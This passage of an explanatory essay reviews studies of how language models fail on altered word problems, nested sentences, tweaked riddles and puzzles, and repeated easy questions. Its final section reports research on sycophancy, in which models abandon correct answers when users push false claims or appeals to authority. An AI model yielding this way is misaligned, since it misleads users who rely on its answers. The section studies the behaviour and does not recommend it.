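The best-known test of this kind for large language models is *GSM-Symbolic*, published by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple in October 2024. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of over 8,000 grade-school word problems, and turned them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of a 100-question exam, and gave these to 25 models.

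Changing only the names made little difference to most models' average scores. Changing the numbers, which alters the answer but not the method, lowered scores more. Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, scored 87% on the original 100 questions and averaged 79.1% on the new ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 94.9%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some models had seen the original questions in training.

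Desi Ivanova and colleagues criticized the statistics of Mirzadeh and colleagues, who had treated each model's score on the original 100 questions as exact. A model that scores 87 on those questions could easily score 84 or 90 on another 100 of equal difficulty, so a fair test has to allow for chance in both the original and the new scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their approach but concede that, on the critics' assumptions, the differences between scores on the original and new questions are not statistically significant.

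Mirzadeh and colleagues also thought it telling that scores varied so much among the 50 exams, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. But luck alone could produce more variation than that. If the model had a 79.1% chance of getting each question right, its exam scores would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and the actual figure was 3.0. The variation is still informative because the experimenters had Gemma2-9B always choose the most likely next token, so the same prompt would always get the same reply. Its scores could vary only if it got the same problem right with some names and numbers and wrong with others. The standard deviation would be 3.0 if the model always got the same result on 64 of the templates and had a 50% chance of being right on each of the other 36.

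A variant called GSM-NoOp produced more striking results. Each of its problems contains a remark that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

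Mirzadeh and colleagues report the following accuracies, in per cent, for the template questions and two altered versions.

| Model | Template questions | Two relevant clauses added | One irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27B | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

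The statistical criticism hardly matters for drops this large. GPT-4o's score fell 32 points, and chance in the choice of 100 questions would rarely account for more than about ten. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason.

### Other explanations for the drop

Extra material alone does not seem to explain why the irrelevant clause makes a problem harder. In the table, two relevant clauses add both text and work, yet GPT-4o scored only 7 points lower with them, and o1-preview scored slightly higher.

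The models may also have had good reason to use the extra details. Math problems for schoolchildren seldom include unnecessary numbers, so a reader who assumes that every detail matters will usually be right. The wording of some GSM-NoOp problems makes the irrelevant details look relevant. In one, the task is to work out how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39, and plenty of people might do the same, because the "if" makes the donation sound like part of the question. The error in the kiwi problem is harder to excuse, since a kiwi's size doesn't affect the count.

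If models were only following a convention of school arithmetic problems, they should drop it when shown that it doesn't apply. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this by putting eight GSM-NoOp problems in the prompt, each with a solution that ignored the irrelevant remark. Llama3-8B did no better, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. This makes it unlikely that those two models were only following the convention, but both are small and the result may not hold for o1-preview.

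Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for the cause inside a model. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so Qu and Gomes wrote their own, along with a control version of each. The control was the same length and contained the same irrelevant number, but in a neutral clause that didn't suggest doing anything with it. They mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B, an open model Meta released in 2024. On hundreds of problems, it answered correctly with the neutral clause and incorrectly with the distracting one, so neither the extra length nor the extra number can explain those errors.

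A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, 80 in this case, each of which revises the internal state it gets from the layer below. Qu and Gomes found that Llama's handling of a word problem falls into stages:

- By layer 22, the state from which the model produces its answer no longer carries names and story details.
- By layer 36, the model has settled which operations to perform.
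- At layer 40, the numbers from the problem come in.
- By layer 80, the result is there.

To find where the distracting clause caused the error, the researchers copied the model's internal state for the control version over its state for the distracting version, one layer at a time. Up to layer 22, the copy fully restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36, it had almost no effect. The error therefore arose between those layers, while the model was choosing the operations.

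Qu and Gomes then identified the attention heads involved, the parts of a layer that carry information from one word's position to another. Doubling the output of 134 heads that worked against the distracting clause corrected 51% of the wrong answers. Doubling a similar number of random heads in other layers corrected 19%, so perhaps a fifth of the errors were marginal enough for almost any disturbance to correct. On problems that the model normally solved, switching off all 297 heads they had linked to choosing operations cut accuracy from 100% to 2%. Two annotators, who didn't know which heads were off, agreed that 91% of a sample of these new failures came from wrong or missing operations. When random heads were switched off instead, the figure was 10%.

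These experiments weaken the case for concluding that a model cannot reason because its score collapsed. Llama has an orderly process for solving word problems, and one stage of it goes wrong when a clause hints at an operation. Still, an orderly process can rely on surface cues. A model that chooses its operations partly by a crude rule like "smaller means subtract" would produce the same pattern.

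All of these results are for models from 2024, and outsiders can't run the same test on a 2026 model because Apple kept its problems private. In Apple's results, the drop in accuracy was already smaller for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, than for GPT-4o (15 points compared with 32).

### Unlikely events in nested sentences

A model can use knowledge of the world as a shortcut instead of following a sentence's grammar. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) compares sentences with the same grammar, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed" and "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". In the second sentence, the waiter delivered the mail, but anyone who goes by what usually happens will say that the mailman did. The sentences differ in meaning, so this isn't strictly a test of invariance, but the model's accuracy should stay the same.

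The CenterBench test has 9,720 questions about 360 sentences at six levels of difficulty. Each level nests one more clause inside the sentence, so a level 2 sentence reads "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed". Half the sentences describe plausible events, and in the other half a program gave each noun the verbs that belong to another noun.

Three models from 2025, answering without test-time reasoning, did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences at levels 1 and 2. From level 3 they did better on the plausible sentences, and the gap grew to just over nine points at level 6. Across all levels, the gap was widest for questions about what somebody did, where the models scored 78.8% on plausible sentences and 51.2% on implausible ones. They did badly throughout on questions about the consequences of somebody's involvement, but slightly better on implausible sentences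 (20.4%) than on plausible ones (14.8%). Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the models relied on familiar associations instead of following the chain of events in the sentence.

Test-time reasoning almost removed the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores for plausible and implausible level 6 sentences on the easiest questions, but it created a gap on questions of medium difficulty. On the easiest questions, reasoning raised the score from 80.9% to 94.6% for plausible sentences and from 43.0% to 91.9% for implausible ones. On the medium questions, it raised the plausible score from 55.7% to 84.1% but the implausible one only from 57.4% to 71.0%. Some of the errors are visible in the reasoning text. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected what the grammar implied and wrote that "no one in this sentence directly reads rights to the mailman", although according to the sentence a teacher did.

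The pattern suggests that the models could follow the grammar but fell back on plausibility when the nesting became too deep. Claude without reasoning correctly answered 95.4% of the easiest questions about implausible sentences at level 1, where a model using only plausibility should have failed.

People also lose track of such sentences. In a small trial, volunteers answered 83% of questions correctly for a plausible sentence at level 1 and 39% for one at level 3. Madhusudan and colleagues argue that plausibility affects people less consistently than it affects models, but each human score comes from three people answering six questions about one sentence, which is too few answers to support that contrast. The trial does show that someone can know English well and still fail, which is a reason not to treat every such failure by a model as a lack of understanding.

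### Easy questions, asked again and again

The best evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026. It is meant to measure whether models answer elementary questions correctly every time. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout but not the underlying logic. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

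Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and all five reached 100% when only one of their repeated attempts had to succeed. On the strictest measure, the family score, they averaged 85.8%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

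Faisal explains the family score as 16 right answers out of 16, from four attempts at each of four prompts. That can't be quite how the calculation works. The testers sampled each prompt six times, and 92.4% is not a whole number of families, since 125 out of 136 is 91.9% and 126 is 92.6%. Kelly and colleagues build on a measure that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, which estimates the chance that k attempts would all succeed from a larger number of samples. If they use it in the same way, a prompt with c right answers out of six gets

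(c choose 4) / (6 choose 4)

where "c choose 4" is the number of ways to pick four of the right answers. Six right answers give a score of 1, five give 1/3 and four give 1/15. Multiplying the scores of the four prompts gives the score for the family, so one slip in 24 answers costs a family two-thirds of its credit.

A measure this strict would produce low scores even if models made only rare, random errors. If every answer has the same chance a of being right, and errors are independent, the expected family score is a¹⁶.

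| | Right on a single try | Family score if errors were independent | Actual family score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Top five models | 96–98% | 52–72% | 80.5–92.4% |

The actual scores are much higher, so the errors cluster. Astra gave about 72 wrong answers out of 3,264. Scattered at random, these would have affected around 56 families, but under the scoring rule above they can have come from 15 at most. Astra therefore made no errors on about nine families in ten and was inconsistent on the rest. This means the model is not equally likely to make a mistake on every question. It also doesn't seem to lack an ability, because it succeeded on the inconsistent families some of the time.

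It is harder to tell whether the changes in wording caused the errors. The family score drops if a model gets one variation wrong, but also if it gives different answers to exactly the same prompt. Comparing a model's consistency on a repeated prompt with its consistency across the variations would separate these two causes.

The scores also don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The questions weren't trivial for people either. Faisal reports that human raters got 90.8% right on a single attempt, which is below Astra's 97.8%. Nobody has published a family score for humans.

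Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, gives the main types as misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Images appear in 58% of the prompts, so prompts with images produced wrong answers at about twice the rate of prompts without them, or more. Extra test-time reasoning also helped far less with images than with text. This makes sense if the model misread the image, because more reasoning about a neon sign won't correct a colour that the model perceived wrongly.

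A model that misreads a sign may still understand colours and spelling, just as a person without their glasses does. These errors are therefore weak evidence about whether models have domain models of the subjects being tested. The exam also has few questions that would provide better evidence, since only six of its 136 families are in the categories for causal reasoning and everyday physics. The text results are more relevant to manipulative prompts. Extra reasoning produced larger gains there, which suggests that models often had what they needed to answer correctly but failed to use it.

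## Errors on familiar questions whose details have changed

A language model can also get a question wrong because a very similar one appeared too often in its training data. For example, it may give the textbook answer to the salt-water version of the ice question, which is a failure of sensitivity.

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse's name is Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to solve, because Monday is the day after Sunday. A model may still reply that the horse's name is Sunday.

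The way models learn makes this error likely. The riddle appears on many websites with its solution, but versions in which the cowboy leaves on Monday are rare, so training almost never penalises a model for ignoring the day he leaves. In the altered riddle, the cowboy, the single night and the question of how this is possible all still point to the memorised solution, and one changed word has to outweigh them. A model that answers immediately has to take that word into account before it writes anything, because if its answer starts with the horse, it will most likely go on to defend that answer.

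### Thirty riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, measured how often models make this error. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer became correct. One original asks what has keys but can't open locks (a piano), and the altered version asks what has keys and can open them (a locksmith, or anyone else with keys). They put each of the 60 questions to nine models ten times, for a total of 5,400 responses, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another language model graded the responses, and its grades closely matched a person's on a sample of 240.

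The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, they had looked for a trick where none was needed. The researchers also gave 100 adults three real and three altered riddles each. The adults did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the real ones. Across all questions, the models averaged 67.9% and the adults 65.8%, so an overall score would have hidden the difference.

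The table gives each model's results in per cent. The "recalled" column comes from a separate memory test and shows how many of the 30 original riddles the model could complete almost word for word.

| Model | Recalled | Real riddles right | Altered riddles right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
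| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |

Some of the questions have more than one valid answer. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one each, but found this too strict and added alternatives for the main results. In the cowboy example, they also accept the reply that he rode a horse named Sunday and left on a Monday. Their list still has gaps. The answer key gives December 25 as the end of Christmas, although many churches celebrate it into January. Another altered riddle includes a railroad crossing and the question of whether you can "spell that without any T's". The answer in the key is no, because "that" contains a T, but this relies on the original riddle's trick of treating "that" as the word to spell. Flaws like these probably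 lowered the models' scores by a few points. They can't explain most of the 34-point drop, because people scored 80.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on the same altered questions.

### Evidence that memory causes the errors

A drop in accuracy does not by itself show that memory is the cause. The altered questions might be harder, or a model might expect a trick in anything that looks like a riddle, whether or not it remembers that riddle. The same problem arises in *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), which uses puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, where the solver works out how a language functions from a few translated examples. Models that gave answers contradicting the altered examples might have memorised the published answers, or they might have fallen back on patterns from better-known languages.

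Fascendini and colleagues therefore tested memory directly. They gave each model the first 40% of the words of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. They chose 40% after a trial run, because 20% was often too little to identify the riddle, while 60% left mostly the closing question, which a model could guess. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the real text, and counted 0.8 or higher as almost word for word. All nine models could complete the riddle about an echo that speaks without a mouth, but there were other riddles that none of them could complete.

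The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered twin. Fascendini and colleagues found that with each increase of one standard deviation in the recall score, the odds of solving the original (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) rose by 43%, and the odds of solving the twin fell by 24%. For a model with average scores, the chance of a right answer would rise from 84.9% to about 89% on the original and fall from 50.7% to about 44% on the twin.

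These opposite effects are hard to explain without memory. If the altered riddles were just badly written, remembering the originals would not make them harder. A general expectation of tricks should lower scores on obscure riddles as much as on famous ones. If good recall were just a sign of a more capable model, it should go with higher scores on both the original and altered riddles. The evidence is still a correlation, since the researchers couldn't make a model forget a riddle and test it again.

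A model can remember a riddle and still solve an altered version of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86.0% of the altered ones, while Opus solved 34.6%. Among the other eight models, though, the three with the worst recall had the three highest scores on altered riddles.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, came closer to an experiment by changing a puzzle's story but keeping its logic. In one famous puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because the three numbers leave different remainders when divided by 3, and they still do after every meeting. If all the chameleons matched, two of the numbers would be zero and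 so leave the same remainder.

Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, so that there are as many purple chameleons as yellow ones. These can now pair off and turn maroon, which makes all 47 chameleons maroon. The reasoning model o1 correctly answered that the chameleons could all become the same color, but it defended this with a garbled version of the remainder argument from the original puzzle. Across 97 puzzles that the researchers made trivial in this way, o1's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 59.8%, and GPT-4o's from 75.3% to 19.6%.

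For 64 of the trivial puzzles, the researchers also prepared a version with the same easy logic in an unfamiliar setting. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. All nine models that received both versions did better with the new setting, by 5 points (o3) to 19 points (GPT-4o). So on some puzzles, the models could do the reasoning but failed to do it when the wording was familiar. This is evidence that a model able to work out an answer doesn't always do so.

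### Stored solutions to altered logic puzzles

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested six closed and five open models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants of them with different answers, and found similar errors. The leading models solved nearly all the original puzzles. On the variants, the closed models scored between 29.5% (GPT-4o) and 59.7% (o3), and the open models between 22.1% and 49.7%.

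The researchers use "phantom recall" to mean reproducing a memorised solution, or the reasoning behind it, when it no longer fits. In one puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room on fire, a room of armed shooters and a room of lions. In the well-known version, the lions haven't eaten for three years and must be dead. The variant says three days, but a model still chose the lions because they would be "dead or extremely weak". The model's answer mentioned three days, so it had processed the new number, but it changed the facts about lions to fit the old conclusion. The lions might be the least bad option anyway, so checking only the final answer could miss this kind of error.

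To see where the reasoning went wrong, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues split 50 solutions by the open models into steps, and each step into a premise and a conclusion. They distinguished these cases:

- A sound step draws a correct conclusion from a correct premise.
- A deductive failure draws a wrong conclusion from a correct premise.
- A compounded failure has a wrong premise and a wrong conclusion.
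- A fortuitously correct step reaches a correct conclusion from a wrong premise.
- A declarative statement only repeats something already established.

Between 46% and 51% of the steps were sound, depending on the model, and roughly 25% to 35% were deductive or compounded failures. A solution can therefore fail even when most of its steps are good. Faulty premises most often gave too little evidence for the conclusion or assumed something the puzzle didn't support. GPT-4o classified the steps and agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time, so small differences between the categories mean little.

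The researchers then tried a more structured prompt. It told the model to read the puzzle twice, list the given facts, solve the puzzle step by step and check the result against the question. It also told the model not to use memorised solutions or assume anything unstated. Accuracy rose for all five open models. The smallest gain was 4.7 points, for Llama (from 30.9% to 35.6%), and the largest was 10.1 points, for InternLM (from 26.8% to 36.9%). Qwen, the most accurate of the five, rose from 49.7% to 56.4%. The models could evidently solve some of the puzzles they had been getting wrong, but most of the errors remained.

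Some of those errors may come from flaws in the puzzles. In one variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot day in heavy rain without getting any fur wet, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. The graders had instructions to reject any answer with a different meaning, however plausible, so answering some variants correctly still depends on guessing what the writer had in mind.

### What changes when models reason first

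Fascendini and colleagues report that none of their nine models used test-time reasoning, but Google's documentation suggests that two of them did. According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons at its highest level by default, and developers can lower the level but not turn reasoning off. The experimenters kept this model's default settings, so it probably did reason, which may be why its score dropped least. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 94.3% to 47.0%, even though developers can't turn off its reasoning either, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. That model sets its own amount of reasoning, and may have done very little for a short riddle.

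A cleaner test compares the same model with reasoning on and off. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, using 80 altered questions based on ten well-known puzzles. Reasoning often made the results worse.

| Model | Right without reasoning (%) | Right with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 |
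| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 |

The models had usually noticed the change. A language model checked the opening paragraphs of Qwen3-32B's reasoning and judged that Qwen3-32B had recognized the altered condition 96.3% of the time. In one version of Fibonacci's puzzle about multiplying rabbits, the pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, decided the infertility must be temporary, and calculated the Fibonacci sequence. A model that answers immediately may fail for a different reason, because it never gives the changed detail enough weight.

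Other comparisons favour reasoning. In the tests by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. But these are different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the gap.

More recent results are also mixed. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight pairs of models, with and without reasoning, on 20 counterintuitive probability problems. Reasoning helped in every pair but one, and ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning scored highest, at 84%. One problem reverses the answer to the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a sheep, and the contestant does better to switch. Here, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep that the contestant wants. The host knows where the car is but can't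 tell the sheep apart, and reveals the ordinary one.

Each door was equally likely to be the contestant's first choice. If it hides the valuable sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host would have done so only half the time. The chance that the first choice is right is therefore

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

so the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch", the solution to the original puzzle.

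*TuringSpace* (2026) examines the reasoning of newer open models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, on interactive visual puzzles. In 293 failed attempts, the models switched from a wrong belief to the correct one only 6.5% of the time, and these switches almost always came after the screen showed that the puzzle was already lost. This figure understates how often reasoning corrects a mistake, because it excludes attempts that succeeded because the model corrected itself in time. Still, it suggests that a model can reason at length in support of its first impression without testing it.

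It is uncertain how often the newest systems still make such errors, because none of these results come from the models that did best on Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's November 2026 test of elementary questions.

### Why people err in the opposite direction

Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people adapt their reasoning to the content of a question, while models respond more to its form. People looked for a trick in 63.3% of the real riddles and only 11.6% of the altered ones. For the models, the figures were 82.7% and 49.7%. Of people's errors on the real riddles, 57.6% came from taking the riddle literally. Most of the others came from looking for a trick and not finding the right one.

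The people and the models faced different tasks. The experimenters excluded any answer from a participant who already knew the riddle, so the remaining answers came from people who had no memorized solution that could mislead them. Participants also had unlimited time and saw real and altered riddles mixed together, so they would soon have learned that some questions were straightforward. The models got each question in a separate conversation and had no such hint. A fairer comparison would use people who know the original riddles by heart and have to answer quickly.

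Such people might make some of the same mistakes. Psychologists use the term "mental set" for the habit of sticking with a familiar method when it is no longer the best one. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) describes a classic experiment by Luchins and Luchins in which people kept using a complicated method they had learned for measuring out water with jugs, even when a simpler one would do. Their method still worked, so this is a milder failing than giving a wrong answer. But people who know that Noah built the ark often fail to notice when a question names Moses instead. The human results therefore show that the altered riddles are easy for someone who reads them fresh, but not that people are immune to the effect of a memorised answer.

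### Whether the model could be correcting a typing error

Someone who sends a famous riddle with one word changed may have mistyped it, and a helpful reader would answer the question they meant. Suppose that of every six people who send the cowboy riddle with "Monday" at the end, five meant to type "Sunday" and one changed it deliberately. A model that always answers the "Sunday" version would then answer the intended question five times out of six.

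This defence works well for some test questions. One variant by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues asks for the chance that two of the three ants on the corners of a triangle collide. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random, and the answer is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the expected answer is zero, because ants going the same way never meet head-on. But nobody can randomly pick from one option, so the wording looks like a mistake. One model's response explicitly interpreted the phrase as a random choice of direction and gave 3/4, which seems sensible given the confusing question.

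Other alterations are too extensive to be accidents. One real riddle describes a doll whose hands don't hold and whose teeth don't bite, and the altered version reverses all four statements to describe a living woman. If each reversal had an independent 1 in 200 chance of happening by accident, all four would happen together about once in 1.6 billion times. Jang and colleagues found that one model treated even an explicit statement that a question was not the Tower of Hanoi puzzle as a typing error, and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

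Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that expecting a trick is rational because questions phrased like riddles nearly always have one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the content calls for a trick. This seems right, because a rational guess would also take into account that the altered question no longer has a puzzle. The cowboy now stays a night and leaves the next day, instead of somehow leaving on the day he arrived.

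When a model suspects a mistake in the question, it can answer the question as written and also mention the famous version. The riddle study discouraged this by asking for one definitive answer and grading replies with more than one as wrong. Some models might have done better in an ordinary conversation, where they could have pointed out a possible mistake. Silently correcting the question is riskier, because a user who asks about ice in salt water and gets the answer for fresh water may never find out that the model changed the question.

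Suspected typing errors do not seem to explain most of the failures, because telling a model that there were none fixed only some of them. Jang and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on 34 competition mathematics problems to which they had added unusual conditions. With reasoning on, the model solved 29.6% of them, compared with 72.8% of the original problems. Adding a note that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model must follow the instructions as given raised accuracy to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on which of three versions of the note was used. The same model did slightly better, at 43.4%, with reasoning off and no note.

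## Giving way to false claims despite knowing the answer

A model can give the right answer and then abandon it because a user disagrees. If models that understand a subject often do this, understanding isn't enough to prevent manipulation. But a model that never knew the answer may give the same wrong reply.

Suppose a user pushes a false answer to each of 100 questions, and two models both end up wrong on 30 of them. The first model knows 70 of the answers and never yields. The second knows 95 but gives up 25 of them (about 26%). Teaching the second model the five answers it doesn't know would only raise its score from 70 to about 74 if it kept yielding at the same rate. If it stopped yielding, it would get 95 right. Training the first model to stand firm wouldn't help, because it already never yields and needs more knowledge instead.

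### Asking first without pressure

Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*. They asked a model each multiple-choice question twice, first plainly and then with a user's objection. The objections included a flat contradiction, an appeal to what most people think and an emotional plea, and none of them named another answer. They used 100 questions about common misconceptions and 100 exam questions, each in six languages. The table gives the four possible outcomes as percentages of trials.

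| Model and questions | Right, then kept | Right, then dropped | Wrong, then kept | Wrong, then changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, misconceptions | 24.5 | 23.4 | 11.0 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exams | 18.0 | 32.1 | 7.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, misconceptions | 40.8 | 22.9 | 9.5 | 26.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, exams | 36.6 | 28.2 | 11.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, misconceptions | 60.5 | 16.5 | 8.3 | 14.7 |
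| GPT-5.4 mini, exams | 60.9 | 18.6 | 6.4 | 14.1 |

Pokharel and Agrawal call the cases in the second column "true sycophancy" and those in the last "uninformed deference". Knowing the answer helped the models resist false claims but didn't guarantee that they would. All three gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. On the misconceptions, GPT-5.4 mini changed 21% of its right answers and 64% of its wrong ones.

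If GPT-5.4 mini guessed among the four options whenever it didn't know an exam answer, about 9% of its right answers would have been lucky guesses. It dropped 23% of its right answers, so guessing can't explain most of the yielding. Yielding also corrected some mistakes. When the first answer was wrong, 40% to 45% of changes led to the right one. A random switch to one of the other three options would do so a third of the time, so the objection may have worked mainly as a prompt to choose again.

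Qwen's results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that knowledge protects a model. On the misconceptions, Qwen got 70% right in English, its best language, and 60% in Japanese, its worst. But it then dropped 64% of its right answers in English and only 10% in Japanese, although the questions were the same. Perhaps developers train models on more English conversations and so teach deference more thoroughly in English, but Pokharel and Agrawal did not test this.

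A model can become more resistant to false claims without learning more about the subject. When told to translate each question into English and reason in English before answering, GPT-5.4 mini gave up only about 3% of its right answers on the misconceptions under pressure, down from 21%. Its accuracy without pressure fell from 77.0% to 76.2%.

### Uncertainty and the cost of checking

One right answer is weak evidence that a model knows something. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, therefore put each ten-option question to a model 50 or 100 times and measured how much its answers varied. If p(a) is the share of answers that chose option a, the entropy is

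H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The entropy of the model's answers is 0 bits when it always chooses the same option, and about 0.47 bits when it chooses one option 90% of the time and another 10%. The researchers then let the model pick from four options, suggested a fifth that was always wrong, and asked for a final decision.

GPT-5.4 switched to the suggested wrong answer on 5.5% of the economics questions it had always answered the same way, and on 21.9% of those where its answers had varied. On medical diagnosis the figures were 16.6% and 18.1%, so certainty made almost no difference there. Guo and colleagues count every switch away from a consistent answer (zero entropy) as pure sycophancy. But a model can give the same wrong answer 50 times, and they did not separate switches from right answers and switches from wrong ones, so some of these switches only replaced one error with another.

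Yielding when unsure can also be sensible. Suppose users object to 10% of a model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, an answer that draws an objection still has a 76% chance of being right, and the model should stand by it. If the model is right only 60% of the time, that chance falls to 20%, and the model should reconsider. Social psychologists call this informational influence, going along with others who may know better, and contrast it with normative influence, going along to avoid conflict.

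In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) varied how hard the user's claim was to check. They used logic puzzles in which a list of clues determines, for example, who owns which pet. Say the user insists that the Dane owns the dog. If one clue states that the Dane owns the cat, that clue alone refutes the claim. If one clue states that the Dane lives in the red house and another that the dog lives in the blue one, the model has to combine them. The researchers measured the difficulty of checking a claim as the smallest number of clues that refute it, computed with a solver program.

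In one experiment, a user pushed the same wrong answer three times in conversations with eight models that had test-time reasoning switched off. The models adopted the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts, 6.4% of those about puzzle questions where one clue refuted it, and 48.0% of those where refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. Each hard puzzle question used the same puzzle and clues as an easy one, so puzzle length can't explain the gap between them.

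A claim that takes many clues to refute is usually about a question that is also hard to answer, so these models may have had no answer of their own to defend. To check this, Yang and colleagues looked at the answers each model gave to the same question in its other conversations, before any pressure. They called the question solvable for that model if at least 80% of those answers were right, and unsolvable if at most 20% were. On the hard puzzles, models adopted the user's answer in 11 of 310 conversations about solvable questions (3.5%) and 114 of 321 about unsolvable ones (35.5%).

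The researchers then retested two of the models with reasoning set to maximum. Before any pressure, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 98.1% of the hard puzzles, up from 24.4%, and Claude-Sonnet-5 solved 100%, up from 69.9%. Neither adopted a wrong answer in any of 1,196 conversations about puzzles and equations, excluding those in which Claude exceeded its token limit. But when the user pushed a personal choice, which has no right answer, GPT-5.6-Luna still endorsed it about 90% of the time.

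These results are much more favorable to the sufficiency claim than those of Pokharel and Agrawal, partly because the two teams set different standards. Yang and colleagues counted a model as able to solve a puzzle only if it did so repeatedly, and as yielding only if it ended up endorsing the user's answer. Pokharel and Agrawal required only one right answer, and counted any later change to it as yielding.

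### Flat assertions and appeals to authority

The wording of the pressure matters too, and more forceful wording isn't always more effective. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, gave five models questions about images such as mathematical figures, clocks and pathology slides. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly without pressure, then asked them again with a user's wrong answer attached. Simply stating the wrong answer was the most effective approach, and models adopted it 57.9% of the time on average. An appeal to authority succeeded 45.1% of the time, an appeal to what other people think 39.8%, and an expression of strong conviction 24.0%.

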